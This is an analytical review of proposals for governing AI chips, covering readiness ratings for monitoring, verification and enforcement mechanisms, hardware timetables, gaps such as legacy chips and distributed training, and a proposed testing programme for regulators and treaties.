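Ansari reviewed proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and grouped them into seven ways to monitor chips, six ways to verify claims about them and seven ways to enforce rules. He rated their readiness on a simplified version of technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from a basic idea to a system in regular use. Some mechanisms appear twice because a simple version is more developed than a secure one.

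| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable: working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records; workload classifiers with cooperative users; rough power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; suspending cloud accounts; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs; limits on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Classifiers that resist disguise; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; chip registers; attestation with existing commercial hardware; limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip; full controls on chip production |
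| Requires R&D: plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip operation counters; attestation of workloads; proof of training; guarantee processors; attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative: no clear way to build it | Shared cryptographic control of training runs; networking limits built into chips |

Ansari rated the most advanced version in the public literature and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Ansari assigned all the ratings alone, without running tests or polling experts, and acknowledges this, adding that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what nobody has publicly demonstrated than of how hard the technology would be to build.

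The categories are also too broad for some regulatory decisions. Shavit's memory snapshots and proof of learning share one rating, although the firmware could work well while the checking method failed, or the reverse. The list has no entry for ending a job, cutting a data centre's power or confirming that every copy of a model has stopped, so the ratings leave out much of emergency shutdown.

### What Koopmanschap and Barten rate

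Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They rate methods only for finding hidden chips, at sites with the equivalent of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s. For the other two tasks, they describe a set of measures and argue that it would be enough. They also list the measures in eight published proposals. Four include kill switches and four include proof of training, but this shows only that the ideas are popular.

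Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for satellite images depend mainly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling machinery normally found on much larger buildings. With 1,000 H100s, the machinery looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In the one test they cite, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is useful evidence, but the sample was small and none of the operators were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if their operators tried to hide them.

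They are more confident about shutdown. They expect complete shutdown to remain reliable even if monitoring fails, because the operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from a single point. This is doubtful for sites with batteries in the server racks or generators that start automatically, and it assumes the operator is willing to cut the power.

Both papers describe on-chip methods as unfinished, but inspections and controls on chipmaking as workable today, because so few companies can make advanced chips. They differ on what will fail first. Ansari worries that advanced chipmaking will spread to more countries, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to stay concentrated in the coming years and think hidden sites will be the bigger problem.

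Avellar and Grunewald rate ten "near-term" checks for export controls, meaning checks that could be in use within about a year. On-site inspection is the only one they consider both established and highly effective. They also expect location checks and surprise requests to return chips to be highly effective, but nobody uses these for export controls yet. Ansari also uses "near-term", but for a stage of development with no date.

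### Why treaties need the least mature methods

Ansari matches the mechanisms to four settings: one country's own rules, an agreement between two states, a treaty with an inspection body, and voluntary action by companies. A national regulator can do a lot with billing records, identity checks and the power to suspend cloud accounts, because it can take a company to court for lying. A rival government can't take the company to court, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

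Ansari's treaty system has six core mechanisms. Four still require R&D: on-chip counters, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches. The other two, physical inspection and control of the chipmaking supply chain, are largely available now.

The mismatch is therefore worse for treaties that limit what chips compute, because these would need the four immature mechanisms or something equally good. States that agreed instead to limit how many chips each could own, or to keep certain sites switched off, could rely mostly on registers, inspections and power readings.

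### The timetable for new chips

Ansari takes the main timetable from the 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If development began at the start of 2027, it would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

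Ansari compares this with how long a few chipmakers will dominate the market, because their dominance would let governments get new features into nearly every advanced chip. That dominance lasts until about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and 2036 in the optimistic one. On the fastest schedule, the chips would become widespread at about the time it ends in the pessimistic scenario. On the slowest, they would become widespread two years or more after that, but before it ends in the optimistic scenario.

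The window dates are only scenarios, so a difference of a year or two means little. The effect of waiting is clearer, since the fastest schedule would have ended in mid-2029 if companies had started when CNAS published its estimate in January 2024.

### What could be ready sooner

Owners can install firmware updates on chips they already have, which avoids designing a new chip and most of the four-year wait. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic firmware licence would take about three months to develop. The newsletter post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* also estimates that firmware updates would take months, but warns that they lack strong security guarantees. Its author thinks the most secure designs would take about a year less than the CNAS timetable, but is "quite uncertain" about this.

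Add-on devices could also save years, because the AI chips would stay as they are. Cankaya's design goal is a monitoring system that takes weeks or months to install, but nobody has built one. Engineers would first have to combine the parts and let outsiders attack the result. States would then have to agree on who guards the equipment and who inspects the wiring. Even if this took two years, it would be much faster than waiting for new chips.

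Firmware needs the chipmaker's cooperation and protects poorly against an owner with a good laboratory. Add-on devices need less cooperation from the chipmaker, but they require guards and inspectors inside the operator's buildings for as long as the agreement lasts.

### Chips that the system would miss

The world already has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and companies will sell many more before any new design is ready. If the stock then doubled every year and nobody retired old chips, the chips made before the new design would be only 6% of the total after four years. That would still be over 20 million chips, and the year-long training run in Shavit's sampling example needs only about 15,900.

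Old chips would need firmware updates, add-on monitoring or frequent inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten favour moving every chip covered by an agreement into a monitored site and switching off any that nobody can verify. Only one of the eight proposals they reviewed includes such a move, and it would demand a great deal of companies that had bought their chips legally.

Chips from other makers are harder to cover. NVIDIA's firmware updates don't work on chips designed in China, and Ansari found conflicting assessments of how far behind Chinese chipmakers are. Ansari also cites Yoon and colleagues, who modeled export controls and found that very strict ones can backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip development. Compulsory off-switches might have the same effect. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, although they expect some training to move to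 those cards.

### Training spread over many sites

Training no longer has to happen in one place. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. One run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than the ones Meta trains, and researchers don't know whether the method can match the largest runs. But an operator could use it to keep each site too small to attract attention.

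O'Gara and colleagues expect training spread across several sites to cause the most trouble for limits on cluster size and for checks on what a group of chips computed. It should affect licences and location checks less, because these apply to each chip separately. Recording traffic into and out of each site might even become more useful, because updates to the weights have to travel between sites.

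### When dangerous training needs fewer chips

Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit gradually allows more capable models. Lowering the limit soon brings many more operators under regulation. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At the chip speed in Shavit's example, a year-long run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations needs about 31,700 H100s, and one of 10<sup>24</sup> needs 32.

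Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. A training run that needs 31,700 chips today would then need about 1,000 in five years. Even on the fastest schedule, the new hardware would not be widespread by then. In satellite images, a data centre with 1,000 chips would be hard to tell from a hotel.

A developer can also get around a limit on individual training runs by training a large model, never releasing it, and using its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the limit. If the rule applied only to released models, it would cover neither. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, so the total for one run reveals little about what a developer did to the model afterwards. Ansari concludes that regulators will eventually have to test what models can do, as well as measure how much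 computing went into them.

### A testing programme

Researchers could answer many of the remaining questions with experiments. The table lists what a regulator could ask for before relying on each method. The last column shows whether each figure comes from published work or is proposed here.

| Question | Experiment | What to measure | Result to require | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do memory snapshots slow a full-size run? | Switch snapshots on for alternate days of a real run on 100,000 chips | Training time lost; stored copies that match their hashes | Under 1% of time lost; 99.9% of copies match | Proposed here; Shavit thinks operators would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than 20% |
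| Can operators repeat training exactly at scale? | Repeat 300 random steps of a full-size run on a second cluster | Exact matches; slowdown of the original run | No unexplained mismatch; under 10% slowdown | Sample size from Cankaya; slowdown from the 2–10% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate; pass marks proposed here |
| Do classifiers work on disguised training? | Pay outside engineers to disguise training as other work | Missed training jobs; false alarms | At least 90% caught; false alarms on at most 0.1% of other jobs | Ansari calls for error rates for power monitoring; figures proposed here |
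| Can a gateway record all of a site's traffic? | Build one and run it at a working data centre | Traffic missed; delay; cost | Under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1%; no unexplained gaps | Cost limits from Cankaya; the rest proposed here |
| Can attackers defeat a prototype chip? | Give independent teams the full design and many samples for a year | Cost per unlocked chip; altered chips that inspectors recognise | Over $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips; inspectors recognise 90% of altered ones | First figure from Petrie's description of the attacker; second proposed here |
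| How often does an off-switch stop a working chip? | Run about 820 chips with off-switches for a year | False stops and their causes | None | Proposed here |
| How quickly can operators stop everything? | Hold 300 unannounced drills at working sites | Time until an outsider confirms that every chip has stopped; copies missed | Every site stops within 15 minutes; no copies missed | Proposed here |
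| Can sites disconnect without harming the grid? | Model a large disconnection, then reduce load in stages at real sites | Frequency; voltage; chips still running on backup power | Readings stay within limits set by the grid operator; no chips keep running | Proposed here; NERC already recommends agreed rates for reconnecting |

The figure of 300 comes from a calculation that Cankaya uses for random checks. If 300 checks find no fault, a verifier can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no fault. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. Repeating 300 steps of a 100,000-step run takes 0.3% as much computing as the run itself.

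Shutdown drills accumulate much more slowly. A site that held four a year would need 75 years to reach 300 drills, while 75 such sites could reach that total together in one year. The pooled result would be meaningful only if the sites used similar equipment and procedures, which is a good reason for regulators to agree on a standard design.

The limit on false alarms comes from the earlier example, in which ten of 1,000 jobs are AI training. A classifier that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 990 would produce about one false alarm, so nine out of ten flags would be correct.

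If 820 chips ran for a year without a false stop, a regulator could be 95% confident that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have no more than about one false stop a day, compared with about 80 ordinary failures a day. Renting 820 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million, but the chips could do useful work during the test. The test would not cover a failure of the licence server, so engineers should also disconnect the server and measure how long the chips keep working.

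### Testing against real opponents

The attack tests matter most for treaties. Petrie's design is meant to withstand a secret project that could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. Ansari thinks the design may allow barely enough transistors for each security block once designers add protection against attackers who disturb the voltage or read secrets from the chip's power use. Engineers won't know whether there are enough until somebody makes the chip.

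The test teams should have many samples because a real attacker would. Cankaya points out that a state could practise in secret on a copy of the verification system, then use only the attacks that had worked reliably. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest regular audits against a version of FIPS, the US government's security standards for cryptographic equipment, adapted for AI chips. Audits would be useful but wouldn't replace an open-ended attempt to break the system.

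Verifiers also need to learn how to recognize honest mistakes. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if states treated every fault as a violation. Each trial should therefore record every mismatch and its cause, once known. Negotiators could then see how many unexplained faults to expect from an honest operator.

Regulators could start half of these tests without any new hardware or firmware features: repeating training, disguising workloads, holding shutdown drills and reducing load in stages. The snapshot test needs new firmware, and the gateway has to be built before it can be tested. The attack and false-stop tests need prototype chips.

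### From pilots to national rules to treaties

Voluntary pilots are the easiest place to begin. They would show how much the methods slow training and how often they break, but would reveal less about security because a company that volunteers has little reason to cheat.

Chipmakers may also need a reason to take part. *Secure, Governable Chips*, IAPS's summary of the CNAS report it worked on, recommends advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product before it exists. For example, a promise to buy secure chips for government data centres would give a chipmaker some return on features that its other customers may not want. The summary also recommends that NIST lead a group of US agencies to coordinate policy.

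National rules could come next, starting with methods that already work. A regulator could require companies to keep job records, admit inspectors and pass shutdown drills. It could add requirements for snapshots and off-switches that take effect only after the technology passes independent tests. Ansari warns against writing laws as if immature mechanisms already existed, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. The kill-switch bills in Congress mostly avoid this problem, since companies could comply using software.

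Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that a later treaty could use. Enforcing the controls would test registers, location checks and surprise inspections against real smugglers. But export checks mainly cover where chips are and who uses them, so they would give little experience in checking training. The US export agency is also short of money. Avellar and Grunewald say the $450 million the administration has requested for it in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap, so they propose that exporters and private auditors do much of the work.

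Ansari proposes starting with national rules, then moving to agreements between two states and finally to a treaty, and compares this sequence with nuclear arms control. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first US-Soviet agreement to limit strategic weapons. States might therefore negotiate a broad treaty on chip registers and inspections while two rivals are still testing stronger methods on each other. Domestic success would also not prove that a method works internationally. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

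### Acting before the proof is complete

The main argument for acting early is that hardware takes a long time to change. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers should develop these mechanisms before governments need them, so that governments can later choose whether to use them. Avellar and Grunewald add that a check can be worthwhile even if some people can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

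Both arguments are stronger for records than for off-switches. An unreliable record may miss a violation or lead to an unnecessary inspection, but the chips keep working, whereas an unreliable off-switch can stop lawful work at thousands of companies. Ansari also warns that weak systems could create a false sense of security and delay better ones.

Chipmakers could reduce the risk by first selling chips with the off-switch in a recording mode, where each security block records when it would have stopped the chip but lets it keep running. A year of this on a large cluster would provide far better evidence about false stops than a laboratory test. Some customers would still object to a dormant switch in their chips, because a later rule might require it to be activated.

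Governments would have to decide before production starts who will hold the licensing keys, even for chips sold in recording mode, because Petrie's design fixes the matching public key in the circuit. On the fastest schedule, production could start in mid-2028. Ansari found proposals for sharing licensing authority among several states, but no detailed design.
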